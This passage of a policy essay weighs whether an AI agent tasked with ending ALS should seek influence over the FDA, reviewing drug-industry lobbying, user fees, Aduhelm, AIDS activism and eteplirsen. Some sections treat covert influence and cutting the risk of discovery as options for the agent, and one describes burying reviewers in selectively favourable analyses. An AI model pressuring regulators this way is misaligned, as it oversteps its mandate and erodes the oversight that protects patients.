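China is also faster. Marston attributed this partly to trials that doctors start themselves and to other routes that bypass the national drug reviewers. Mondaq reports that getting from early discovery to a trial application is 50 to 70 percent faster in China and Australia than elsewhere. Much of that work happens in laboratories, so trial rules can't explain the whole difference. China overtook the United States in phase 1 trials in 2021.

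These countries show that lighter rules for early trials can save significant time, but they also make it less useful for an agent to change the American rules. Singh's company already places early trials in Australia or Europe when clients want speed, and the ALS agent could recommend the same to its hospital without lobbying anyone. The hospital would still need later trials that satisfy the FDA to sell the drug in the United States. Some members of Congress also want to stop the FDA from considering certain trial data from China.

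### How many years influence could gain

The estimates below assume that the agent gets what it asks for. They describe the time saved on one successful drug.

| What changes | Years saved | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA decides in one or two months instead of ten | 0.7 | What a priority voucher promises |
| Lighter requirements before the first human trial | 0.5 to 1 | The FDA's estimate for the earliest stage |
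| Less paperwork and shorter gaps between trials | 0.3 to 1.7 | A tenth to a half of the 3.4 years |
| An earlier outcome in the pivotal trial | 0 for fast diseases, 1 to 3 for slow ones | An answer after two years instead of three to five |

The third estimate is mostly a guess. It goes no higher than half because hospitals, ethics boards and companies cause much of the lost time, and pressure on the FDA wouldn't affect all of them. The fourth estimate depends on finding a surrogate endpoint that predicts how patients will fare. ALS progresses faster than osteoporosis, so a surrogate would probably save less time in ALS trials.

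An agent that got everything it wanted from regulators would save 1.5 to 3.4 years on a drug for a fast disease and 2.5 to 6.4 years on a drug for a slow one. Getting about half of what it wanted would save roughly one to two years for the fast disease and one to three for the slow one. The earlier worked example assumed one year, at the low end of these last two ranges. Even a one-year saving would be valuable across all medicines. *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long* (Macias, 2026) describes a report that puts the economic value of cutting approval timelines by one year at more than $10 trillion.

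The hospital's current molecule would get much less of this, because rules change slowly. The change on bone density took 12 years, and the single ethics board has been under discussion for four. The molecule might finish its trials before a new rule was in place. For that drug, the agent could realistically get a quicker decision, which would save about eight months, and perhaps some help at the start. The larger savings would mostly go to later drugs, including other companies'. That matters to an agent told to end ALS, but not to one told to win approval for this molecule.

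By the earlier formula, influence is worth more than another candidate if the number of candidates, times the chance of success, times the years saved, exceeds a drug's useful life of ten years. A 50% chance of cutting every final review by 0.7 years would justify the effort for an agent with more than 28 candidates, and a 50% chance of saving 3.4 years would justify it for an agent with six. But saving 3.4 years would require several agencies and many hospitals to change what they do, so the chance of success would be much lower. If it were 10%, the agent would need more than 29 candidates, almost the same number as for the faster review.

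## What drug companies have gained by lobbying and funding the FDA

Whether influencing regulators is a better investment than another drug candidate depends heavily on how likely the influence is to work. The 50 and 10 percent chances used so far are only illustrations. Drug companies have tried to influence the FDA for decades, so their record is the closest thing to real evidence. But a company earns money from any drug it can sell, so its incentives are closer to those of an agent told to "win approval" than to those of an agent told to end ALS.

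### Most of the visible lobbying is about prices

The pharmaceutical and health product industry spent a record $457.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to OpenSecrets' *Drug companies involved in TrumpRx boosted lobbying by 23%*. It spent another $131 million in the first three months of 2026. *Lobbying Expenditures and Campaign Contributions by the Pharmaceutical and Health Product Industry* (Wouters, 2020) used disclosures to calculate that the industry spent $4.7 billion from 1999 to 2018, more than any other industry. That is an average of $233 million a year in 2018 dollars, and the 2025 figure is about 50% higher after inflation. Both sources include makers of medical devices and food supplements in their totals, though drug companies and their trade associations made up 17 of the 20 biggest spenders in Wouters's data.

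The drug companies' filings, like Anthropic's, don't show how much of the money went on approval, but the bills they name give a rough idea. According to OpenSecrets, 17 companies that joined TrumpRx, a White House drug discount programme, together spent nearly $134 million on lobbying in 2025, and 13 of them lobbied on a House bill that would give pills four more years before Medicare could negotiate their prices. Public Citizen's *Hundreds of Lobbyists Hired to Undermine Drug Price Negotiations* (2025) counted 545 lobbyist-client pairings on three bills about those negotiations. Bloomberg Government's *PhRMA Lobbying Remains Near Record High, PBMs Drop* (2026) reported that the main trade group, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), has also been fighting a plan to tie American prices to lower foreign ones. Companies also lobby on patents, which keep cheaper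 copies off the market.

None of that gets a drug approved, so the $457 million is a poor guide to what companies spend on influencing approval, which could be a small fraction of it. An agent that wanted ALS patients treated might even oppose the companies on prices, since more patients can get a cheap drug than an expensive one, although high prices also attract money into research on the next drug.

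### What user fees pay for

The industry's largest lasting gain from the FDA was a set of deadlines for drug review, which it won openly by agreeing to pay fees. Before 1992, Congress funded drug review, and the FDA faced no penalty for being slow. Companies and patients both complained about the wait. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a company pays a fee when it applies for approval, and the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA promises to decide 90 percent of applications by a fixed date. Since 1997 the deadline has been ten months for a standard drug and six for a priority one. The law must be renewed every five years, so the FDA could lose the money if it kept missing its deadlines.

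In 2008, industry fees paid for about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Industry now pays for about two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs, according to FDA budget summaries. It pays for nearly half of all the FDA's work, including work on food, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds*.

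The FDA keeps the fee whether it approves or refuses the drug, and a refusal on day 300 meets the deadline as well as an approval does. So the fee buys a company a faster decision but not a favourable one. It also gives the company's trade association a part in writing the rules for the next five years.

The FDA and the industry negotiate those rules in a document called the commitment letter. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, PhRMA, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO) and the Consumer Healthcare Products Association represented the companies in the latest round. FDA minutes show the two sides exchanging revisions almost line by line. Consumer groups had separate meetings. At an April 2026 meeting, the FDA gave them an overview of an agreement it had already worked out with the industry, and they raised concerns about transparency and about independent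 researchers' access to data (FDA, 2026). The Petrie-Flom Center cites academics who call the FDA "unique in the degree to which industry sets the terms of the agenda".

The FDA published the proposed letter for 2028 to 2032 on 14 August 2026. According to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), the FDA would prioritize reviewing plans for pivotal trials, and would have to give a specific reason for offering only written answers to a company that had requested certain kinds of face-to-face meeting. A sponsor would pay half the application fee if it had run at least one new phase 1 trial in the United States. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) adds that the FDA would also gain the option to extend a review deadline once at its discretion. Public comments closed on 16 October. The FDA must send the letter to Congress by 15 January 2027, and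 the current law expires at the end of September 2027.

The letter would continue a scheme in which the FDA works with sponsors on new endpoints for rare diseases, and would add up to ten workshops on rare-disease research. The hospital with the ALS molecule would care most about this part of the letter, because earlier endpoints save the most time on slow diseases. Anyone may suggest a topic for the workshops, but the three trade groups had already negotiated the scheme's terms.

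Review times have fallen by about 1.4 years since 1992. Carpenter, the political scientist who co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, and three colleagues found in *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003) that reviews became faster as the FDA gained staff, and that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid for them. Congress could presumably have achieved the same speed by funding the staff itself. The companies got reviewers hired when Congress wouldn't pay for them, which also benefited patients.

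### Approvals just before the deadline

Reviewers may miss things if a deadline makes them hurry. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) tested this in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*.

A study of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008 found that once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a waiting drug in month six as in month four. The rate then fell nearly twelvefold by month eight. Before the deadline, approval in month six was relatively unlikely. Standard drugs showed a similar pattern, and the peak moved from month twelve to month ten when their deadline did.

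Carpenter and colleagues then compared what happened after approval to drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline and to all the others, 337 drugs in total, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. They suspect that reviewers under pressure skimp on the final stage, when they settle the label and the plan for managing risks.

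The difficulty of the drugs can't be the whole explanation. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and cause more trouble later, but the most difficult should miss the deadline altogether, which would put them in the comparison group. The small numbers are a bigger problem. In an earlier version of the work, 15 percent of 88 last-minute drugs had serious safety problems, against 5 percent of 226 others, or about 13 drugs against 11. If four of the 13 really belonged in the other group, the rates would be 11 percent and 7 percent. Carpenter corrected that version in 2008 after the FDA found mistakes. He admitted missing four or five black-box warnings, and said the FDA had missed many of its own.

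In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 study with what they considered clean data and more plausible controls. They found no robust or statistically significant link between the deadlines and later safety problems. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had a stake in the answer, but anyone with the data could check the errors they reported. The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approves drugs, but it is much less certain that they made the drugs more dangerous.

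Even if they did, this would not be capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. Companies wanted quick decisions but did not want their drugs withdrawn, and Carpenter and colleagues describe the safety problems as a loss that patient groups and perhaps the companies had not expected. An agent that pushed for faster review in good faith could also fail to foresee safety problems.

### Jobs for former reviewers

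Drug companies can also offer regulators jobs. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, then both at Oregon Health & Science University, used LinkedIn and other public sources to look up the careers of 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010. According to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*, 26 had left the agency, and 15 of those went on to work or consult for drug companies. Bien and Prasad couldn't trace the other 11, as TIME's *Is the FDA Too Cozy With Drug Companies?* reported, so the true number may be higher.

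Prasad told TIME that he didn't suspect overt collusion. He worried that a reviewer with an eye on a future employer might be "less likely to put your foot down". The study can't show whether that happens, because it didn't compare the decisions of reviewers who left for industry with those of reviewers who stayed. People who know how to assess a cancer trial have few other places to work. (Prasad later ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and gene therapies, where companies complained that he put his foot down too often.)

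Better evidence comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest when firms were hiring, and later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, a sign of lower quality. This is close to what Prasad feared. But a team of doctors, statisticians and chemists reviews each new drug, so one reviewer hoping for a job has less say over the result than a patent examiner does.

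Officials also leave other health agencies for industry. *The Revolving Door In Health Care Regulation* (Kanter and Carpenter, 2023) found that 32 percent of people appointed to the Department of Health and Human Services between 2004 and 2020 left for industry. The net flow to industry was greatest from the agency that runs Medicare and from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

### Lobbying and fraud

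A company might also lobby to avoid scrutiny. In *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (2011), Frank Yu and Xiaoyun Yu studied large accounting frauds that came to light between 1998 and 2004 in all kinds of industries. Fraudulent firms that lobbied avoided detection for 117 days longer on average than those that didn't, and regulators were 38 percent less likely to catch them. Fraudulent firms spent 77 percent more on lobbying than honest ones, and 29 percent more in the years when they were committing fraud than in other years.

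The last comparison is the most informative because it measures each firm against itself, so the firm's size or line of business can't easily explain the result. It suggests that some managers lobbied because they had something to hide. It doesn't establish that lobbying caused the delay, since a manager careful enough to hire lobbyists may also be better at hiding a fraud. The frauds were also against investors, and the FDA doesn't police company accounts. Still, the result matters for the earlier model of covert influence, in which reducing the risk of discovery became more valuable as the agent's pipeline grew. Ordinary-looking lobbying might be one way to reduce that risk.

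### Aduhelm

Critics most often cite the case of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug made by the American company Biogen. It is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen ran two large phase 3 trials of the same design and stopped both in March 2019, after an interim analysis predicted they would fail.

More data then arrived from patients who had stayed in the trials. In one trial, patients on the high dose now appeared to decline 22 percent more slowly than patients on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other, the high dose did no better than placebo. About a third of the patients on the high dose had brain swelling, mostly without symptoms.

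A company with one good trial and one bad one would usually have to run a third, but Biogen went to the FDA instead. In May 2019 its head of research met informally at a conference with Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neuroscience office, as STAT later revealed. That summer Biogen and FDA staff set up a joint working group to go through the data. Two committees of the House of Representatives investigated, and in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (December 2022) they counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between Biogen and the FDA in the twelve months from July 2019. The true number is unknown because the FDA didn't keep a full record.

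The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. The FDA's statistician disagreed with the document's favourable account of the evidence. In November 2020 the committee considered whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, none voted yes, and one was uncertain.

The FDA approved Aduhelm anyway, in June 2021. It had spent nine months considering the drug for ordinary approval, but switched to accelerated approval after a council of senior FDA scientists raised objections. This let the agency rely on the fall in amyloid as a surrogate endpoint, and it completed that part of the review in about three weeks. Three members of the advisory committee resigned in protest. The House committees called the process "rife with irregularities". They also found that Biogen had accepted a label covering every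 stage of Alzheimer's, although its own staff knew the trials had enrolled only people in the early stages. The FDA replied that it had based the decision on science and that frequent contact with companies is part of its job.

Biogen gained little from the approval. It priced the drug at $56,000 a year and later halved the price. Medicare, which insures most Americans with Alzheimer's, would cover it only for patients in clinical trials, and the European regulator refused to approve it. The drug's sales in 2021 were about $3 million, and Biogen abandoned it in January 2024.

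The 115 contacts between Biogen and the FDA may have led to the approval. But Dunn and some of his colleagues may have talked to Biogen so often because they believed that clearing amyloid helps patients. That belief wasn't absurd, since a later antibody that also clears amyloid modestly slowed decline in a large trial. The House committees had emails and interviews, far more evidence than most studies of influence have, and still couldn't say what the FDA would have decided if it had worked less closely with Biogen. It is safer to conclude that close contact helped the FDA adopt Biogen's reading of its data before any outsider had examined it, and that a vote of ten to nothing didn't change the FDA's view.

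STAT exposed the private meeting within weeks of the approval, and the approval stood. Biogen later lost the drug because insurers and doctors didn't believe in it. If this case is typical, a cure-seeking agent risks less from exposure than in the earlier model, where an agent caught using covert influence would lose its whole programme. This applies at least to contacts that are irregular but not criminal.

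### Lobbying over the FDA's head

Biogen tried to influence the FDA's scientists, but in 2025 companies began appealing to the people above them. *Pharma lobbyists focus on a surprising new target*, a STAT report from February 2026, draws on accounts from ten people, including lobbyists, FDA officials and an executive who were involved. One lobbyist told STAT that the advice on any FDA matter used to be to "leave it alone", but clients were now asking whether they could influence the process, a conversation the lobbyist had never had before.

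Drug companies could seek priority vouchers, which the White House used, according to STAT, to reward companies that went along with its policies. EMD Serono cut its fertility drug prices and got a fast review and tariff relief. Eli Lilly cut its weight-loss drug prices and got three vouchers. Four FDA officials said that Lilly then kept mentioning its pricing deal in meetings about another product, a multidose injector that had no voucher, and that the commissioner's office kept asking how the review was going. The FDA approved the injector in January. A spokesperson said the decision reflected the consensus of the career scientists who reviewed it.

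Senior FDA officials had doubts about the vouchers. George Tidmarsh, who ran the drug centre from July 2025, told reporters that he had questioned the programme's legal basis and thought this had contributed to his removal. Officially, he resigned in November during an investigation into whether he had used his powers to pursue a personal vendetta, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA names Tracy Beth Høeg, fresh from vaccine safety probe*. Richard Pazdur, who had led the FDA's cancer work for many years, succeeded him. Pazdur also questioned whether the programme was lawful, according to press reports at the time, and filed for retirement after about three weeks. One worry was that a small group of agency leaders oversaw decisions that career reviewers would normally make.

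Moderna's flu vaccine is the clearest case of pressure that seemed to work. In February 2026 the FDA told the company that it wouldn't review the application. Moderna's lobbyists complained to the White House, two people told STAT, and the FDA changed its mind. The White House denied any involvement. The FDA approved the vaccine in August, BioSpace reported. If the lobbying did cause the reversal, it got Moderna a review that the data still had to pass, and it arguably corrected a mistake. Lobbyists told STAT that companies only wanted a fair hearing for good products and weren't trying to get bad ones through, and the ALS agent would say the same.

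Drug companies paid three lobbying firms close to the White House nearly $11.7 million in 2025, up from $2.2 million the year before. But one lobbyist said it was unclear whether the new approach had worked, and a White House official called it "still a bad bet".

### Six acting or permanent chiefs, and counting

One reason it is a bad bet is that the people keep changing. Five people led the FDA's drug centre in 2025 alone, according to BioSpace's *COVID Contrarian Tracy Beth Høeg Named as FDA’s Acting CDER Chief*. By May 2026 at least ten had held the top jobs at the two main review centres since the start of 2025. Prasad left at the end of April, while the FDA was investigating his conduct at work. Makary, the commissioner, resigned two weeks later. He has since said that tobacco companies used their connections in the administration to press him to approve fruit-flavoured vapes, and that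 he wouldn't do it. (The FDA regulates tobacco as well as drugs.)

Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer who had been the agency's top food official, then became acting commissioner. Michael Davis took over the drug centre and Karim Mikhail took over the vaccine and gene therapy centre, and both now hold their jobs permanently. In November the White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner, Heidi Overton. CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally* reported that it named Brenner acting commissioner on 30 November. She had been one of the leaders who oversaw the voucher programme. Diamantas's resignation took effect on 4 December. The oncologist Jeff Vacirca, who sits on the boards of two health companies, is due to start as deputy commissioner for drugs early next year, according to BioSpace's *Sara Brenner to lead FDA again as Diamantas prepares to step down*.

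Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so the FDA may have acting commissioners for the next two years. Bill Cassidy, the Republican who chairs the Senate health committee, has warned that the health secretary would probably find short-term commissioners easier to influence. Drug companies would find it harder to build useful relationships with them, because a relationship that takes a year to build is of little use if the official leaves after three months.

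### The case against capture

Carpenter has spent much of his career arguing that the FDA is more independent than its critics think. *Reputation and Power* (2010) explains the agency's conduct mainly by its desire to protect its reputation as the public's guardian against bad drugs. Doctors, patients and Congress defer to the FDA because they trust it. If it approves a drug that kills people, the public finds out, and the agency loses some of the reputation on which its power depends. That gives officials a reason to resist companies, even those that pay the fees.

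Carpenter doesn't deny that industry has influence. His chapter *Corrosive Capture?* in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* describes a contest at the FDA between the agency's autonomy and industry pressure. In corrosive capture, an industry weakens rules it finds expensive until they fall short of what the law or the public interest requires, whereas the firms Stigler described used rules to keep rivals out. Corrosive capture is the kind that an agent seeking a cure would be most likely to cause. Carpenter thinks it is a real danger at the FDA, but that the evidence falls well short of showing the agency has been captured. In an exchange with the physician Marcia Angell in the New York Review of Books, he objected that her picture of a passive agency ignored, among other things, that the FDA's warning letters to drug companies about advertisements had doubled since 2008.

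Recent FDA rejections partly support him. The agency twice rejected a melanoma treatment from Replimune before approving it in August 2026. In November it rejected Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy for the second time, and the company's chief executive told BioSpace that the agency had taken a dislike to the product. Scores of industry leaders had signed an open letter in November 2025 complaining that the FDA had become unstable, which they would have had little reason to do if the industry controlled the agency.

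But refusals don't rule out capture, because an agency can be hard on most companies and generous to a few. Danny Finley's *Worst of Both Worlds* gives the example of Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Its phase 3 trial missed its main goal and the FDA's reviewers found the evidence unsatisfactory, but a senior official approved it over their objections. Two teenagers who took it later died of liver failure. Finley argues that user fees have left the FDA exposed to industry without protecting it from politicians.

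For 2025 and 2026, the politicians look like the larger problem. Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman whose Massachusetts district is full of biotech companies, told STAT that the companies had faced a prisoner's dilemma. They could have lobbied together for a stable FDA, which would have helped all of them, but "one by one they walked over to the White House" to make their own deals. Under the standard definition, capture requires an industry to turn regulation repeatedly towards its own interest. These deals were closer to the White House selling individual companies access to a regulator it controlled.

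### Why the record can't supply a chance of success

The record doesn't give us a real number to replace the invented 50 percent in the earlier formula, and a lack of data is only part of the reason.

A company is more likely to lobby when its drug is in trouble. Disc Medicine hired its first lobbying firm in January 2026, and STAT reported the following month that it had recently received an unfavourable decision. A comparison of companies that lobby with companies that don't might therefore find more refusals among those that lobby, making lobbying appear to backfire. Lobbying could also look more effective than it is if a large company lobbies constantly but wins approvals because it runs good trials. Failed lobbying also mostly goes unreported. STAT could report on Moderna because the FDA reversed itself in public, but a lobbyist whom the White House ignored has no reason to tell anyone.

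A convincing study of companies' influence would need them to gain or lose it for reasons unrelated to their drugs. Congress's changes to review deadlines came close, since they applied to every company at once. Those changes also provide the best evidence of an effect, although the effect is on timing. Otherwise, the record shows that companies can get meetings, faster decisions and second hearings. Cases such as Aduhelm make it plausible that they sometimes get approvals that the evidence doesn't justify, but any estimate of how often would be a guess.

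### What an agent could do for itself

Few of these methods are equally open to a drug company and to an AI agent working for a hospital.

| Method | What an agent could do alone | What it would need from people |
|---|---|---|
| Commenting on guidance or on the user-fee letter | Nearly all the research and drafting | Someone to submit it |
| Frequent contact with reviewers | Analyses, emails and preparation for meetings | A sponsor, and officials willing to talk |
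| Negotiating the user-fee letter | Draft wording | A place in a trade group |
| Offering jobs to reviewers | Find out who might be interested | Real jobs, and years of patience |
| Going through the White House | Choose the arguments and the moment | Money, personal ties and something to trade |

The gains in the last two rows depend on things that intelligence can't easily replace. Eli Lilly had a best-selling drug to discount, while a hospital with one molecule has nothing that the White House wants, however well its agent writes. An agent that worked for a big drug company could use that company's money and contacts, and Anthropic already has a former PhRMA chairman on its board. In those cases the agent would add skill to influence that its owner already had.

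Frequent contact with reviewers suits an agent much better. Biogen's 115 exchanges in a year must have occupied many senior people. An agent could prepare that many in a week, each with a new analysis of the data, and could keep asking indefinitely. It could do this openly, within the rules for meetings between sponsors and the FDA, and every analysis could be accurate while still favouring the drug. Reviewers would have to read them all. The FDA's drug centre had a net gain of only ten employees by the end of September 2026, so a reviewer with forty such messages from one sponsor may have little time to look for what they omit.

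## Whether easier approval helps someone who wants a cure

A reviewer who misses something in an agent's forty messages may approve a drug that doesn't work. A drug company can still profit from such a drug, as Biogen might have from Aduhelm if insurers had paid for it, but approving it doesn't help an agent told to end ALS. So although the companies' record is a fair guide to what an agent could get from a regulator, it doesn't reliably show what the agent should want.

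Patients who campaign for new drugs are a closer match, since they gain only if the drug works. But someone with a year to live may sensibly take a drug with a one-in-twenty chance of helping, while an agent acting for everyone who will ever have the disease also has to care about what doctors learn during that year.

### What AIDS activists asked for

On 11 October 1988, at least 1,000 activists tried to shut down the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 150 of them. Members of ACT UP, the group behind the protest, carried a handbook of more than forty pages that explained INDs, the relevant laws and the routes to approval, according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025). At the time, AZT was the only approved drug for AIDS, and many patients could not tolerate it or no longer benefited from it.

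ACT UP wanted the FDA to approve drugs sooner and to let patients have them after phase 1. It also wanted to end placebo trials, which it considered unethical for people with a fatal disease, and to test new drugs against existing or other experimental treatments instead. It said it still wanted drugs to be safe and effective and was only asking the FDA "to do it quicker". These demands were hard to combine, because if a trial compares two experimental drugs and the patients on both do equally badly, nobody can tell whether either drug is better than nothing.

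Eight days after the protest, the FDA announced faster procedures for life-threatening diseases. If a drug looked promising in early tests, the agency could let the company skip the final phase of trials, which would cut the usual three to seven years by a third to a half. The protest may not have caused the change. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs* reports that the commissioner, Frank Young, said he had been working on the plan for four years. The administration already wanted to deregulate, and the plan grew out of a request from a task force on regulation led by Vice President George Bush, who was then running for president. It largely formalised what the FDA had already done for AZT.

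Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman who oversaw health policy, warned that smaller and faster trials would "identify only the obviously helpful or obviously dangerous drugs". Most of the AIDS drugs that followed did not clearly fall into either group.

### Four levels of proof

By 1992 the FDA had several ways to get a drug to seriously ill patients before the usual proof was complete. David Kessler, who succeeded Young as commissioner, described them in a 1994 speech, *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture*.

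| Route | What the drug must show | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel track, for people with HIV who can't join a trial | It is "promising" | Unapproved, and free to the patient |
| Treatment IND (1987) | It "may be effective" | Unapproved, but the company may charge |
| Accelerated approval (1992) | An effect on a surrogate endpoint "reasonably likely" to predict benefit | On sale, with proof of benefit to follow |
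| Traditional approval | Substantial evidence of benefit | On sale |

Many patients used these routes. *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval* reports that 4,804 patients received AZT in 1986 and 1987, before it was approved, and that 29,430 received a later drug, 3TC, between 1993 and 1995.

The model for accelerated approval was the drug ddI. Its maker, Bristol-Myers, applied in April 1991 with results from phase 1 studies of 170 adults and 98 children, which would normally be weak evidence of whether a drug works. A controlled trial was under way but wouldn't finish for about a year. The researchers let the FDA see the patients' CD4 counts early. These measure the immune cells that HIV destroys. The counts had risen slightly in patients on ddI, and the FDA approved it in October. Six months later the company had persuasive evidence that the drug helped patients, along with data supporting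 a lower and safer dose.

That is how accelerated approval is supposed to work, and it got ddI to patients at least six months sooner. The next AIDS drug, ddC, went less well. Mark Harrington, an activist who had helped press for faster approval, writes in *Access Versus Answers* (1996) that the only solid study of ddC on its own found twice as many deaths in the first year as among patients on AZT. The FDA still approved ddC for use with AZT, based on CD4 counts from a small trial split into six groups. Hoffmann-La Roche promised follow-up studies but, according to Harrington, never carried them out. In 1993 a separate trial found that the combination was no better than AZT alone for patients who had already taken AZT.

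Harrington thought the incentives had made this likely. A company whose drug is already on sale has little to gain from a study that might show the drug doesn't work, and he thought the FDA would find it almost impossible to withdraw a drug unless the side effects were appalling. Another activist, who had voted to approve the ddC combination, later wrote for the Treatment Action Group that industry was manipulating desperate patients into demanding inadequately tested drugs. An agent that cared only about patients could be useful to a drug company in the same way.

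### The activists who asked the FDA to wait

The Treatment Action Group (TAG) grew out of ACT UP and included some of its best-informed members. In 1994 TAG learned that Roche wanted accelerated approval for saquinavir, the first of a new class of HIV drugs called protease inhibitors. The evidence came from a 24-week trial of 302 patients, 99 of whom had taken the combination that Roche wanted to sell. On 16 June, TAG and three other AIDS organisations wrote to Kessler asking him not to invite the application yet.

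Treatment Action Group's *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* (1994) gives several reasons. Too few people had taken saquinavir for long enough to show whether it was safe. Nobody had tested whether CD4 counts or virus levels predicted benefit for this class of drug. Roche's planned follow-up studies were too weak to measure how well the drug worked, and Roche had already broken its promise on ddC. Patients would face a "deadly double bind", in which refusing the drug might shorten their lives by months and taking it might harm them without any benefit.

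The letter also said that once the FDA approved saquinavir, researchers would feel obliged to compare each new protease inhibitor with it instead of a placebo. If saquinavir's benefit was unknown, a new drug that merely matched it would be equally hard to judge. Approving a drug on weak evidence can therefore weaken the evidence for later drugs, which matters much more to someone trying to end a disease than to a company selling the first drug.

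TAG proposed a very large, simple trial instead. Patients with CD4 counts below 500 would receive one of two doses of saquinavir or a placebo, and could keep taking any older HIV drugs they chose. The sickest patients, and those for whom every standard treatment had failed, could get saquinavir outside the trial. TAG first estimated that the trial would need 18,000 people. Peter Staley, a TAG founder, explained in the magazine POZ why it had to be so large. After the first AZT trial, researchers had compared new drugs with AZT instead of a placebo but hadn't made most trials bigger, so a trial could typically detect a new drug's benefit only if the drug was at least 50 percent better than AZT. Those smaller trials would have missed drugs with moderate benefits, even though several such drugs together might have made a good treatment.

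Staley also asked who gained from early access. As a well-informed patient with a specialist doctor, he could make his own guesses about unproven drugs. In the public clinics of New York and Newark, he wrote, most doctors wouldn't bother with a drug unless a study had shown that it helped. Patients at those clinics were therefore unlikely to get a drug without such evidence.

The reaction was furious, and more than 50 organisations united to defend accelerated approval, while Roche rejected the giant trial, according to POZ's *Protease Inhibited*. Kessler heard from both camps and said the FDA stood firmly behind accelerated approval, though he agreed that it should do more to make sure follow-up studies were under way when it approved a drug. In *AIDS Activists, FDA Regulation, and the Amendment of America's Drug Constitution*, the legal historian Lewis Grossman argues that the activists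 were most deeply divided over whether it is acceptable to limit dying people's freedom to try a drug so that others can find out if it works.

TAG insisted that it did not oppose accelerated approval. Its conditions, which Harrington (1995), in *Position Paper on Accelerated Approval for Invirase Brand Saquinavir*, restated, were that

1. trials measuring survival or disease progression were well under way and likely to give an answer
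2. controlled studies showed a favourable combination of changes in CD4 counts and virus levels
3. the drug's safety was reasonably well understood and acceptable
4. the company gave patients outside the trials access to the drug.

TAG got part of what it wanted. Roche doubled one of its main trials from 1,500 patients to 3,000. Another company, Abbott, used a TAG design in which patients added either Abbott's drug ritonavir or a placebo to any older drugs they chose. In February 1996 Abbott announced that ritonavir had halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS, and the FDA quickly gave it full approval. The FDA had given Roche's drug saquinavir accelerated approval in December 1995, which Kessler called the fastest approval of any AIDS drug so far (Los Angeles Times, 1995). Five months after that approval, Roche had evidence that saquinavir prolonged survival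 when combined with an older drug.

Harrington, one of TAG's leaders, calls the campaign at least a qualified success, and he had reason to see it that way. Saquinavir turned out to work, so any delay would have led to deaths. But it isn't clear that TAG caused a delay, since Staley reports that the FDA had already told Roche it was applying too early. Some people also made a good case to Kessler against huge trials. They said these would achieve little until better drugs arrived, and that small trials would then be enough. Ritonavir partly supports their argument, because a trial doesn't need 18,000 volunteers to show that a drug halves deaths in six months.

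### Eteplirsen

Patients who want a cure can also press for a drug with little evidence that it works. Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that mostly affects boys. Their bodies can't make working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, and most lose the ability to walk by their early teens. Eteplirsen, a drug made by Sarepta Therapeutics, is meant to help about 13 percent of patients make a shortened form of the protein.

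Sarepta's main trial had 12 boys. Four took a placebo for the first 24 weeks, and then all 12 took the drug. Sarepta compared their walking with that of untreated boys from other studies. This is a weak design for a walking test, because a boy who knows he is on a promising drug may try harder, and families who join a trial may differ from those who don't. After about three and a half years of treatment, the boys' dystrophin averaged 0.93 percent of the normal level.

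In April 2016, dozens of parents, patients and doctors urged an FDA advisory committee to support eteplirsen. The committee voted 7 to 6 that the evidence didn't justify accelerated approval, and the FDA's own reviewers agreed. Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug centre, overruled them. Ellis Unger, a senior official under her, appealed to the commissioner, Robert Califf, who deferred to Woodcock. The FDA approved the drug that September, relying on the small rise in dystrophin as a surrogate endpoint. Its label included a statement that a clinical benefit had not been established.

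The FDA told Sarepta to run a trial comparing the approved dose of eteplirsen with higher doses and to report by 2021. The trial started only in 2020 and had no answer by the deadline. Sarepta has published comparisons in which treated boys declined more slowly than untreated boys from other studies, but these have much the same weakness as the original evidence. The European regulator refused to approve eteplirsen in 2018. In November 2025, a placebo-controlled trial of two other Sarepta drugs that work in the same way, for boys with different mutations, missed its main goal. This is evidence against eteplirsen, though it doesn't prove that the drug fails.

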